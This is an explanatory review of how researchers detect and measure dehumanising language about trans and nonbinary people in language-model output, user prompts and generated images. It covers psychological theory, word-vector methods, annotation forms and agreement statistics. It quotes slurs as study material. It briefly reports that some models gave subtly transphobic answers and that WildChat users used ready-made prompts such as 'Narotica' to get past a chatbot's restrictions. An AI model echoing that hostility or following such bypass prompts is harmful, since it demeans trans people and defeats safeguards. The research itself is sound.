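# Stereotypical dehumanising language about transgender people in generated text, and how such harms are assessed

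## What dehumanising language is and how a text generator comes to produce it

Dehumanising language denies people human qualities. It may openly compare them to animals or machines, or describe them as if they had no feelings, judgement or individuality. Psychologists have long studied it in propaganda, medicine and pornography. More recently, researchers have begun to look for it in the output of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of that work concerns transgender and nonbinary people.

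*Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) records a generated story in which a "demiman", a person whose gender is partly male, is half machine. This portrayal is dehumanising because it takes away part of the character's humanity. In the interview study *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), one participant objected that ChatGPT's responses to prompts about a nonbinary person were "reducing the identity of a non-binary person to a struggle". That is a stereotype, a simplified belief about what members of a group are like, but a character who struggles still has feelings and a will, and so remains human, if predictable.

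Transgender (or trans) people have a gender that differs from the sex recorded at their birth, while cisgender people have one that matches it. Nonbinary people have a gender that is not solely man or woman. In *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies*, Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues (2021) point out that many nonbinary people also call themselves trans, and that these English terms poorly fit some identities elsewhere, such as the muxes of Oaxaca in Mexico. Census figures cited in *The association between microaggressions and mental health among UK trans people* put trans people, including nonbinary people, at 0.5% of the population of England and Wales and 0.44% of Scotland's.

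### Two senses of being human

Computational work on dehumanising language relies heavily on the psychologist Nick Haslam's review *Dehumanization* (2006). Haslam objected that most writers on the subject had never defined the "humanness" that victims lost. He distinguished two senses. Uniquely human qualities, such as civility, refinement, moral sensibility and higher thought, separate people from other animals. Human nature covers what is typical of people whether or not animals share it, such as warmth, emotion, curiosity and the capacity to act on one's own will. He compared this second sense to wings, which are central to being a bird even though other creatures have them. In three studies by Haslam and his colleagues, participants rated personality traits on both senses of humanness, and the two sets of ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

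Haslam describes a form of dehumanisation for each sense of humanness. Animalistic dehumanisation denies people uniquely human qualities, so they appear coarse, childlike and ruled by appetite. It goes with disgust and contempt, and casts them as inferior. Mechanistic dehumanisation denies people human nature, so they appear cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable with others of the same type. It typically goes with indifference, and makes people seem distant or alien more than inferior. The half-machine demiman is a literal example. The two forms can occur together, as in violent pornography that both degrades women and treats them as objects.

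Neither form needs an explicit comparison. Haslam draws on the psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and colleagues, who found that people attribute more "secondary" emotions, which they regard as uniquely human, to their own group than to outsiders. They found no such gap for anger and other emotions that people share with animals. Leyens's group called the effect infra-humanisation. In fiction, it would mean trans characters who feel fear and anger but never remorse or compassion, though no single sentence in the story would look offensive.

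This subtle form is hard to separate from stereotyping, and Haslam does not draw a sharp line between them. He counts a stereotype as everyday dehumanisation if it denies a group either kind of human quality. A story in which a trans woman has surgery is neither stereotyping nor dehumanising. But if surgery is the only thing that happens in her life, and other people make every decision about it, the story comes close to what critics of modern medicine call dehumanising, where procedures are performed on a passive body without regard for the patient's individuality. Two careful readers could both cite Haslam and still label that story differently.

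Psychologists still disagree about how broadly to define dehumanisation and whether the subtle measures of it are valid. Vaes, Dapor and colleagues (2026), in *A Process Account of Dehumanization*, defend the broad view that dehumanisation comes in degrees, need not be literal, and differs from dislike, since people may like sexualised women and still dehumanise them. Hui and Kung (2026), in *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation*, set out the case against many of the subtle measures. In one review they cite, 121 of 152 infra-humanisation studies had used secondary emotions that were also more prosocial than the primary ones, so people who did not attribute remorse to outsiders may only have been rating them as less nice.

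Hui and Kung then ran a test with words balanced for niceness, asking 235 children in Hong Kong, aged 9 to 12, to rate imaginary peers. Some of these peers did not conform to gender norms, which is not the same as being trans. The children gave both kinds of peer equal shares of human emotions and traits. In an earlier study by the same two psychologists, however, children of that age rated gender-nonconforming peers as more animal-like and used fewer words for mental states when describing them. So open and subtle dehumanisation need not occur together. Even animal insults may not do their added harm by making the target seem less human, since the experiments in *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* trace that harm to how undesirable the target comes to seem. People who label generated text therefore have to distinguish nastiness from the denial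 of someone's humanity, which many of psychology's own instruments have failed to do.

### What trans people report

In most research on the dehumanisation of trans people, psychologists ask trans people how others have treated them, rather than asking observers how human they find trans people.

Anzani, Lindley and colleagues (2021), in *Being Talked to Like I Was a Sex Toy*, surveyed 466 trans and nonbinary people about sexuality and asked whether they had ever felt fetishised, a word the researchers deliberately left undefined. In all, 64.2% answered "yes" (38.0%) or "maybe" (26.2%). Of those 299 people, 142 described an experience in writing. Many wrote of feeling like a sexual object or less than human. One man recalled that his date kept listing things he wanted to do to him, never with him. Others described having their identity denied, and some found the experience positive or mixed.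 The respondents had answered flyers on online community sites, and 72.5% of those who wrote an account were white, so the 64.2% figure can't be generalised to all trans people. The written accounts are more useful because they show that objectification consists of treating someone's body or trans status as if it were the whole person.

Cascalheira and Choi, in *Transgender Dehumanization and Mental Health* (2023), surveyed 292 trans women and men to study how dehumanising treatment relates to mental health. They combined experiences of sexual objectification and microaggressions (small everyday slights, intended or not) into one dehumanisation score. They then fitted a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates several paths at once, which accounted for 55% of the variation in general mental health. Dehumanisation had no significant direct link to mental health,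 and the only significant indirect path ran through shame. However, the sample was not random, and a good fit shows only that the answers are compatible with this causal explanation.

Some trans patients describe both of Haslam's forms without using his terms. In the German interviews reported in *Why do transgender individuals experience discrimination in healthcare*, one person used "circus animal syndrome" to describe how staff kept coming to look. Another said that professionals sometimes saw only a sexual object.

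None of these studies involved generated text. They show which portrayals trans people have reason to recognise and resent, but not whether reading such a portrayal in a chatbot's story has any comparable effect.

### Why misgendering needs its own tests

Misgendering means referring to a person with a pronoun, title or other gendered word that does not match their gender. Psychological studies classify it differently. Anzani and colleagues classed it as a microaggression, separate from sexual objectification, while Cascalheira and Choi's score counts microaggressions as part of dehumanisation. For model output, it makes sense to keep misgendering and dehumanisation apart, because either can occur without the other. A story can call a trans man "she" throughout and still give him wit, doubts and ambitions, or it can get every pronoun right and portray him as half machine. The pronoun "it"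 insults most people by treating them as a thing, but some people have chosen it as their own.

Checking pronouns is also much easier than judging a portrayal, and researchers have built several benchmarks (standard sets of test items) to do it. *I'm fully who I am* (2023) measured misgendering in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and ChatGPT and found it most often with the pronouns that trans and nonbinary people use. In one of the multiple-choice items in *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), a person named Alex uses the pronoun "xe", and the model picked "male" when the expected answer was "non-binary". The expected answer is also open to question, because Dev and colleagues stress that pronouns do not correspond neatly to genders.

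For *ProText*, a more recent benchmark, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues at Apple (2026) had 100 native English speakers write 640 short texts, each about a person. In April 2025, they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken, to rewrite each text once as journalism and once as humour. When the original used "he" or "she", the models misgendered the person in under 5% of cases. When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a "he" or "she" that followed the stereotype. For example, a Mrs Thompson whom the original called "they" became "she". These results are useful for understanding how the models handle pronouns, but they don't measure how often the same models would portray a trans person as less than human.

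### From next-word prediction to a dehumanising sentence

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

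where the bar means "given". In training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that the tokens that really came next receive higher probabilities.

A model can therefore generate a degrading sentence without having any opinion about trans people, as long as the context makes the degrading words likely. Earlier words also affect which words are likely to follow. Once "half" has appeared in the description of a character, for example, "machine" becomes more likely. Since the software usually picks among the likely tokens partly at random, the same prompt can produce a harmless story on one run and a degrading one on the next.

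The most common explanation for why such words are likely after a mention of a trans person is the training text. For a blog post, *What's in my big data?*, the researcher Eddie Ungless searched several of the large collections that developers use to train language and image models, and found plenty of outdated, inaccurate and offensive language about trans people. The phrase "trans-identified", which Ungless describes as a coded term among people hostile to trans women, appeared 32 times in LAION, a collection of captioned images. That is a tiny number for a collection of that size, and could hardly affect a model on its own. Ungless also makes a broader and more important point, that people outside a community often write the text and captions about it, so models learn the associations that outsiders make.

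Dev and colleagues examined GloVe and BERT, two older systems that represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, and found derogatory adjectives associated with terms for nonbinary people. This is evidence that models do pick up bad associations, but whether those associations account for any particular sentence from a modern chatbot is still conjecture. Ungless calls the link to the sexualised and stereotyped output of image generators only "plausible", and Dev and colleagues describe the effects of limited or tainted data as loosely hypothesised. A proper test would train the same model twice, with and without the hostile text, and compare the stories the two versions generate.

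Scarcity may do as much damage as hostility. Dev and colleagues found that terms and pronouns for nonbinary people are so rare in training text that GloVe and BERT learn unstable, nearly meaningless representations of them. A model that has rarely seen "demiman" may rely on the parts of the word, or on better-known words that resemble it, such as "demigod", and so produce a half-human character without anyone's malice. The link between poor representations and the half-machine story is a guess, but it would be easy to test by putting invented words of the same form into the prompt and seeing whether those characters also come out half human.

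The 19 nonbinary people whom Dev and colleagues surveyed in the same paper anticipated some of these problems. Respondents suggested that automatic summaries might fail to recognise nonbinary people as people, and that identity checks on social media might mistake their accounts for fake or non-human ones. All 19 knew something about AI, all but two were white, and they were mostly imagining harms rather than reporting them.

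The user may be another source of dehumanising language, since a chatbot that tends to agree with users could echo their contempt. Some users do supply such material. *Dehumanization of LGBTQ+ Groups in Sexual Interactions with ChatGPT* (Leto, Vásquez and colleagues, 2025) found it in sexual prompts but did not examine the chatbot's replies. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* put real questions about trans identity from the website Quora to two popular models and examined their answers. Both models mostly gave answers supportive of trans people, even when the question was highly transphobic. Some answers were highly transphobic, however, and the hostility was often subtle enough that it took trans readers with different backgrounds to see it. Simple agreement with the user therefore looks like the exception, at least for questions, but the result may not apply to other tasks, such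 as a request to write a demeaning story.

After a model has learned to predict the next word, developers usually adjust it with sample conversations and with preference training, which makes it favour the responses that people liked better in comparisons. This extra training can shift the tone of what the model generates about trans people, for better or worse. It is the easiest of these influences to isolate because researchers can give a model the same prompts before and after it, and some have done so.

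### The vocabulary of measurement

To find out how often any of this happens, researchers collect many outputs and label them. The labelling is called annotation: people known as annotators read each text and answer set questions, such as whether it likens a person to an animal. Since annotators disagree, studies report an agreement coefficient, a number that shows how far they agree beyond chance. The common form is

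κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two annotators read 100 stories, each marks 10 as dehumanising, and they give the same label to 90 of the 100. That sounds excellent. But two people marking 10 stories each at random would agree on about 82, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Both of them marked only five of the same stories.

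Anzani and colleagues, with three coders, reached very high agreement on their themes, with values from 0.85 to 0.96. They first met several times to settle the themes, and they resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. Agreement is harder for annotators who work alone from a written guide.

Because human annotation is slow, some studies use a model judge, a language model that labels another model's output. Kotek and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 3.5 identify the pronouns in each rewritten text, then checked every label by hand. This method suits pronouns, but to label dehumanisation the judge would have to detect the kind of subtle hostility that required trans readers to interpret it in the Quora study.

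After labelling the data, researchers test whether a difference between groups could be due to chance in the sample. Anzani and colleagues compared how trans men, trans women and nonbinary people (grouped somewhat more broadly) had answered the question about fetishisation. The p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, was 0.09. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05, so this result was not significant. That does not prove that the groups are alike, and 0.09 is not the probability that they are.

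The number came from a chi-squared test, which compares the counts in a table with the counts expected if group and answer were unrelated. Researchers often prefer Fisher's exact test for small counts. It compares the observed table with every other table that has the same row and column totals.

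## Measuring dehumanisation with word vectors in newspapers and chatbot prompts

Annotators can't realistically read thirty years of a daily newspaper, so *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) estimates dehumanisation from the words that appear around a group's name. It examines how the New York Times wrote about LGBTQ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender and queer) people from 1986 to 2015. Leto and colleagues (2025) applied most of the same method to what people type into ChatGPT during sexual conversations. Neither study measured text generated by a model. The method could be applied to such text, but it would have the same weaknesses.

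### Scoring words in the New York Times

Mendelsohn and colleagues took four elements from the psychology of dehumanisation that can be detected in vocabulary: very negative evaluation of a group, denial of agency (people's control over their own actions), moral disgust, and comparison with vermin. They collected 93,977 paragraphs containing at least one LGBTQ term. They left out "trans" and "queer", which mostly had other meanings in the early years, and "transgender" only became common after 2000, so their detailed results are about the words "gay" and "homosexual". They used "American" for comparison, which, like "gay", can be a noun or an adjective.

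Their simplest measure of negative evaluation used a dictionary that scores 20,000 words from 0 (most unpleasant) to 1 (most pleasant). They averaged the scores of the words in each paragraph, but first had to delete the LGBTQ terms from the dictionary because its raters had given "transsexual" 0.264 and "woman" 0.865. The averages also don't reflect what a sentence means. A report that only two of seven politicians at an event clearly supported gay marriage scored a high 0.777 because it contained words like "supported" and "marriage".

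A dictionary of 900 verbs captured the writer's attitude more closely. For each verb, it records how a writer who uses it probably views the subject and object, so "A attacked B" is scored as negative towards A and slightly positive towards B. This measure did not account for negation, and it needed complete phrases, only 39 of which were found for "homosexual" in 2015. On both measures, the newspaper's language about LGBTQ people as a whole became more positive over the thirty years.

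Two measures of agency gave conflicting results. A similar verb dictionary, which rates someone who searches as more in control than someone who waits, showed LGBTQ people being portrayed with slightly less agency over time. A measure based on whether nearby words suggest power showed an increase.

Newspapers rarely express disgust or compare people to vermin outright. Only three of the paragraphs explicitly mentioned the comparison with vermin, and all three criticised it. Mendelsohn and colleagues therefore took a different approach to measuring disgust and vermin, using word vectors to look for indirect associations.

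### Word vectors, concept vectors and cosine distance

A word vector is a list of numbers that represents how a word is used. The program word2vec learns these vectors from a body of text by adjusting them until each word's vector is good at predicting the words around it. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they never appear together.

Each vector can be pictured as an arrow, and the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

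cos(A, B) = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

Here A · B means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and ‖A‖ is the arrow's length. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is 0 for arrows that point the same way, 1 for arrows at right angles and 2 for opposite ones. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used vectors from an enormous collection of web pages. In these vectors, "scientist" had a similarity of 0.767 to "researcher", 0.204 to "smart" and 0.036 to "instead".

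To represent an idea such as disgust, researchers average the vectors of several words that express it. The result is a concept vector. Real vectors often have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose "filthy" is (4, 3) and "obscene" is (4, −3). Their average, (4, 0), is the disgust vector. If a group's name is (3, 4), then

cos = (4 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (4 × 5) = 12 / 20 = 0.6

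and the distance is 0.4. If "person" is (0, 5), its cosine with the disgust vector is 0 and its distance is 1. In this invented text, people use the group's name in contexts more like those of "filthy" and "obscene" than they do "person". That is all the number means. It doesn't show that anyone called the group filthy.

Mendelsohn and colleagues represented disgust with a published list of more than thirty words and word stems, such as "disgust", "sin" and "pervert", and vermin with words such as "rats", "cockroaches" and "fleas". They averaged the vectors for each list, giving common words more weight. They trained ten word2vec models for every year and reported 95% confidence intervals to show how much the distances varied.

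LGBTQ terms as a whole moved away from both disgust and vermin over the thirty years, although they always stayed closer to both than "American" did. "Homosexual" was closer to both than "gay" was, and it moved closer to disgust after 2000. The improvement for the other terms is partly due to changes in news topics. The disgust list includes many words for disease, so the distance from disgust grew when the newspaper wrote less about AIDS, even if journalists' attitudes toward gay people had not changed.

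The same team checked the vector measures against human judgement. For each measure, they chose 120 paragraphs from the two extremes and had three paid online workers rate every paragraph. The workers' ratings agreed with the measures of evaluation, disgust and vermin (p < 0.0001 for each), but not with the measure of agency (p = 0.19). The gap between the extremes was widest when workers judged the attitudes of people mentioned in a paragraph, and narrowest when they judged the attitude of its author. A newspaper that reports a bigot's speech can therefore look dehumanising on these measures, and so could a story in which a villain insults a trans character whom the reader is meant to side with.

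### What people asked ChatGPT for

Leto and colleagues started from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They kept the English conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had marked as sexual, then deleted the chatbot's replies because they were studying how people, not models, portray LGBTQ people. That left about 38,000 user messages. The study therefore can't show whether ChatGPT refused these requests, softened them or made them worse.

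They scored negative evaluation with a program that labels each sentence positive or negative. They built concept vectors for disgust and vermin as before, but left out agency and added objectification, their version of the mechanistic form of dehumanisation. Their object vector averages the vectors for "thing", "item", "machine" and a few other words, including "it", "this" and "that". They averaged the vectors for "person", "people", "individual" and "individuals" as a neutral comparison.

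Terms for LGBTQ groups were, on average, farther from the concepts of objects and vermin than the neutral words were. Terms for bisexual people and gay men were also slightly farther from disgust than the neutral words, but terms for lesbians were closer, and transgender terms were the closest of all the groups. Sentences about trans people and lesbians also had more negative sentiment scores. Leto and colleagues describe these two groups as more dehumanised than the others, but they also write that the differences between groups "are not stark". Some of the prompts they read were not demeaning. In one, a woman slowly accepts that she is a lesbian and ends up engaged.

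### What the distances can hide

The encouraging result about objectification is the easiest to doubt. Mendelsohn and colleagues considered comparing LGBTQ terms with "person" and "people", but decided against it because word vectors are sensitive to grammar. "Person" and "thing" are both vague nouns that fit into many of the same sentences, so their vectors may be close together even in text that doesn't treat people as things. That alone could make "lesbian" or "transgender" look less objectified than "person". "Person" is also not gender-neutral. Bailey and colleagues found that words for people in general are closer to words for men than to words for women.

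The object words also miss most of what trans people mean by objectification. A request that reduces a trans woman to her genitals does not have to contain "machine" or "item". One prompt that Leto and colleagues judged dehumanising asks for a chapter about a "hot lesbian couple" who perform for straight men. Its only word from the object list is "that", in "couple that love".

The disgust result has the opposite problem, because the word list contains "slut", "whore" and "lewd", which are common in erotica and often express approval there. The transgender terms could be closest to disgust because users despised trans people, or because prompts about them used more pornographic language. Those are different findings, though a trans reader might object to both. Antoniak and Mimno (2021) warn in *Bad Seeds* against reusing a word list from one setting in another without checking it again.

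Averaging can also hide differences between a group's terms, and the result depends on whether the distances or the vectors are averaged. In the toy example, if a group has one term at (5, 0) and another at (0, 5), their distances from the disgust vector are 0 and 1. Averaging the distances gives 0.5, but averaging the vectors first gives (2.5, 2.5), whose distance is only about 0.29. A group whose terms all had a distance of 0.29 could get the same score, even though none of them was as close to disgust as the first term. Leto and colleagues' methods section describes averaging the vectors, but several of their captions describe averaging the distances, so it is unclear which they did.

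This matters because the study's transgender list mixes terms such as "trans" and "transwoman" with the slur "tranny" and the word "hermaphrodite", which the study found closer to disgust than other LGBTQ terms. A few hostile or outdated words could have pulled the whole group towards disgust. "Nonbinary" appears only on the broad LGBTQ+ list, so the study has no separate result for nonbinary people.

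Slurs are hard to measure with word vectors, even when each term is examined alone. Some trans people use "tranny" about themselves with affection, while others use it as an insult or a pornographic category, and word2vec combines all these uses into one vector. Leto and colleagues acknowledge that sentiment programs also fail to account for in-group use, which may have made their sentiment scores too negative. They also found "faggot" among the terms farthest from disgust, and suggest this is because some users have come to see gay men as desirable. That may be right, but the word can still be harmful.

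Even if the word lists were perfect, it would be hard to know how reliable the differences are. Leto and colleagues report no confidence interval or significance test for the distances, and describe training a single word2vec model. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* (2018), Antoniak and Mimno repeatedly trained vectors on resampled versions of the same texts. In some cases, the ten words closest to a given word in one run were all different from the ten closest in another. Results were less stable for smaller collections of text. Antoniak and Mimno recommend averaging over many models trained on resampled texts and never relying on a single model.

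Significance tests can also mislead here if they treat averages as raw data. In *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) simulated word lists with no bias and calculated a popular bias score that compares averages. About 38% of the simulations produced a score that would normally look large. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue for analysing the individual distances between words and including control words, some unrelated to people and some that describe people without stereotypes.

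The 38,000 turns may also come from far fewer than 38,000 people. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, found that 2% of the users who requested fiction in the English part of WildChat accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Some asked for nearly the same story for months. Leto and colleagues kept only unique turns, but a turn that differs from another by one word still counts as unique. Users also pasted in ready-made prompts designed to get around the chatbot's restrictions. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, counted 3,903 uses of one of these, called "Narotica", by 211 users. A few heavy users could have produced much of the association between trans terms and disgust, and resampling by user rather than by message would show whether they did.

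The transgender result is weak evidence that users dehumanise trans people more than other groups, but it is a reason to read those prompts closely.

### Running the same measures on the replies

The replies could also be measured, because Zhao and colleagues published both sides of each WildChat conversation. They collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to the two models. The replies are longer than the prompts on average, so they would give word2vec more text to learn from. However, each model version would need its own vectors. About three quarters of the conversations used GPT-3.5, and the share of replies flagged as toxic fell sharply after OpenAI updated its models in June 2023, so pooling all the replies would be a mistake.

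The larger obstacle is that a chatbot's reply repeats much of what the user asked for. If someone requests a story about a "slutty" trans woman, the word will probably appear in the story, and the distance between word vectors will reflect the user's request as well as the model's tendencies. To separate the two, researchers would have to run a counterfactual comparison, sending a model the same requests with only the identity word changed, for example from "trans woman" to "cis woman", and comparing the stories. They would also need many resampled word-vector models, better control words, and trans readers to check whether the passages with extreme scores are dehumanising.

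New stories would also allow a test of current models, since GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are long outdated. Realistic requests are easy to find. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) identifies 275,635 story prompts in a later, larger release of WildChat, 43.5% of them explicit. The later conversations need some care, however. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in activity and uses only conversations from before September 2024.

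Nobody seems to have published such a test with these dehumanisation vectors. The closest work on generated text is *Unequal Voices* (2025), which tests whether models portray queer people with the full range of human experience in stories and conversations. The models' output differed between queer and non-queer contexts on three separate measures, but such a difference is not necessarily dehumanising. Mendelsohn has since used language models instead of word vectors, in *When People are Floods* (2025), to find dehumanising metaphors in what people write about immigration. A model that processes whole passages might detect that a demiman is described as half machine, even where the word "demiman" is too rare for word2vec.

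## Labelling dehumanising features by hand in a study of images and a study of slurs

Human readers can catch dehumanising portrayals that word vectors miss. But to count these portrayals, researchers need several people to label them in the same way, and "Is this dehumanising?" is too vague to get consistent answers. Ungless, Ross and Lauscher (2023) broke it down into simpler questions about pictures of trans, nonbinary and other gender-minority people in *Stereotypes and Smut*. The image generators they tested are long outdated, but their questions can be adapted to text.

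### An annotation form for images

Ungless and colleagues used ten prompt templates. Five were neutral, such as "A (trans status) person", and five came from real captions that described, for example, someone at a corporate event or stroking a dog. They filled the templates with terms such as "transgender", "nonbinary", "queer", "two-spirit", which some Indigenous North Americans use for their gender, and "latinx", a gender-neutral word for people of Latin American descent. For comparison, they also wrote some prompts with "cisgender" and others with just "man", "woman" or "person". They treated these plain terms as implicitly cisgender, because captions rarely mention that someone is cis.

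This produced 231 prompts. DALL·E mini, DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion v1.5 each generated four images per prompt, and six annotators labelled 984 of the images, about a third. The annotators came from the researchers' institutions, lived in Europe and had varied cultural and gender backgrounds.

Most of the questions came from research on dehumanisation. Annotators recorded whether a person appeared at all, because showing an identity only through objects fits Haslam's mechanistic form of dehumanisation. They noted whether a face was clearly visible, since research on images of refugees had found recognisable faces humanising. They also rated photorealism on a four-point scale, because early trials had produced many cartoonish figures, which might reinforce the belief that some genders aren't real.

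The researchers asked about nudity as a proxy for sexualisation, citing Anzani and colleagues' work on fetishisation to justify this. The questions about flags, symbols and text drew on the idea from linguistics that people tend to label what departs from the norm and leave the norm unlabelled. Always showing trans people with a flag therefore presents them as exceptions. Annotators also counted the people in each image and recorded whether anyone was not white, which relates more to narrow representation than to humanness.

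These features are evidence of dehumanisation only when they appear more often for one identity than for another, because none is dehumanising in itself. Ungless and colleagues acknowledge that nudity need not be sexual, and one of their templates described a demonstration, where flags are normal.

### What the annotators found

Nudity appeared in 12% of images for trans terms and 14% of images for two-spirit terms. Both rates were significantly higher than the rate for the plain terms (p = 0.016 and p = 0.009, Fisher's exact test). With Stable Diffusion, adding "transgender" to a prompt about men touring a public park led to far more nudity.

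However, the rate for prompts that said "cisgender" was 8%, possibly because the word contains "gender", so part of the effect may come from mentioning gender at all. The researchers prefer the plain terms as the comparison because they reflect the norm. That makes sense for judging what users will see, but "cisgender" is better for isolating the effect of the word "trans". The paper reports no test of the difference between "trans" and "cisgender" prompts.

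Symbols or text appeared in 28% of images for nonbinary terms (p = 0.038 compared with the plain terms), and flags appeared in 18% of images for queer terms (p < 0.001). The researchers mention no correction for multiple comparisons, so the 0.038 result is especially fragile. Average photorealism varied only slightly, from 2.2 for two-spirit terms to 2.8 for latinx terms, with the plain terms at 2.7.

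The paper does not compare the groups on how often people were missing from the images or had their faces hidden, the two features closest to its theory of dehumanisation. The researchers do describe some two-spirit figures as looking subhuman, but their evidence that the models sexualised trans people is stronger than their evidence that the models made them look less human. Even the nudity rates may be too low, because Stable Diffusion's safety filter replaced some suspected pornographic images with black squares, most often for "transgender".

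The form did not cover some problems. The models often took "two-spirit" literally and drew two people. DALL·E 2 gave trans women at a corporate event beards or muscular frames. Some trans women do look like that, so no single image is wrong. The stereotype is a distributional harm, visible only when all the women look that way. The researchers suggest adding a question about it.

A good score on the form would not necessarily mean good representation either. In the same paper, 35 people from gender minorities rated possible fixes. Having the model ignore identity terms would probably have reduced the nudity and the flags, but respondents strongly disliked the idea, and interviewees feared that such shortcuts would erase their community. The most popular fix was to train the models on more images of people like the respondents.

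### How to read an agreement of 0.8

Each annotator labelled a separate batch of about 150 images, so most images had only one label. To check reliability, two of the six annotators labelled the same additional 100 images. Their agreement averaged 0.8 across all the questions on a coefficient called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the disagreement observed, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels had been shuffled at random. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, each sort ten items into two categories, 0 and 1. They differ on four items, so Dₒ is 0.4. Together they use 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. The probability that two labels drawn at random from these twenty will differ is

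Dₑ = (2 × 14 × 6) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.442

and α is 1 − 0.4 / 0.442, or about 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60% of the items and still do little better than chance.

Alpha resembles the κ coefficient described earlier, but it pools everyone's labels when estimating chance agreement, so it works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. On a rating scale, it can also count a large disagreement more heavily than a small one. By a common convention, values of 0.8 or above are considered reliable, and values between 0.667 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

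Agreement averaged 0.8 but varied widely. It was perfect on whether an image contained a person and only 0.56 on whether it contained a flag, even though spotting a flag sounds easy. The rarity of flags may partly explain this, since rarity lowers α just as it lowers κ. If two annotators each see flags in 10 of 100 images, but only 6 of those images are the same, α is 0.56, so a few smudges of colour that could be flags are enough to produce the low score.

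The check also leaves out four of the six annotators. One of them might have counted bare shoulders as nudity while another did not. Each batch contained a balanced mix of prompts, so such a difference should mostly have added noise rather than making one identity look worse than another.

### When the right label depends on who is speaking

A labeller can identify a flag in an image without knowing who made the image, but judging language can require knowing who wrote it, especially when it contains reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group have adopted for themselves. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets by people who listed nonbinary pronouns in their profiles and who seemed to be using slurs without contempt. They removed the slur from each tweet to make 109 templates, then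 filled the gap with each of eight slurs, including "tranny", "sissy" and "queer".

The researchers recruited six trans and nonbinary annotators through the community group Queer in AI. Two of them labelled each post under two assumptions about its author. The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets, and 82.4% of the same posts harmful if the author was an outsider.

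The instructions created part of this gap. In Dorn and colleagues' definition of harm, nine of the eleven criteria, including negative stereotyping and attacks on a minority, applied only to outsiders. An insider's post counted as harmful only if it made someone reasonably fear injury or defended an oppressive system such as sexism. The annotators still had to use their own judgement, and they were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur or objected to one. But the two percentages don't show what the annotators would have decided without those instructions.

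The rule probably also helped the annotators agree. Agreement (κ) was 0.80 for insiders' posts and 0.60 for outsiders', where the annotators had more criteria to weigh. The researchers then removed 88 posts that one annotator had called harmful and the other harmless, which gave them a cleaner set for testing automatic detectors but excluded the most disputed cases.

Not all theorists of prejudice accept this exemption for insiders. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (Deligianni, Horne and Doumas, 2026) tells annotators that a woman's statement can still be misogynistic, because women can absorb demeaning beliefs about women. The two positions are compatible if slurs and beliefs are treated separately. A trans woman who calls herself a "tranny" may change what the word expresses, but the claim that trans women are never rational is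 demeaning even if she makes it.

### How badly the detectors did

Dorn and colleagues tested two toxicity classifiers, Perspective API and Detoxify, and three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They reported precision (the share of flagged posts that were harmful), recall (the share of harmful posts that were flagged) and a score that combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

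The detectors did worst on 464 posts that should have been easy because the wording made it clear that the author was an insider, for example by using "us". With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged 93% of the harmful posts among these, but only 5% of the posts it flagged were harmful, which gives an F1 of 0.10. No detector had an F1 above 0.24, even when the researchers told the language models who the author was and gave them worked examples.

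Two features of the test made the detectors look worse. Detoxify had already scored the original tweets as highly toxic, so choosing them made its failure partly inevitable. Harmful posts were also very rare. The published scores suggest there were about 15 among the 464 posts, and if so, flagging every post would have given a precision of 3%. GPT-3.5's precision was hardly better at 5%, which still supports the main conclusion that it flagged posts because of the slurs and made little use of context.

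More recent systems have the same problem, though researchers have not run this kind of test on the strongest current models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight systems, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, on 300 posts containing slurs against gay people, Black people or women. The systems' agreement (κ) with the majority of community annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. WildGuard, a system built to moderate conversations with chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

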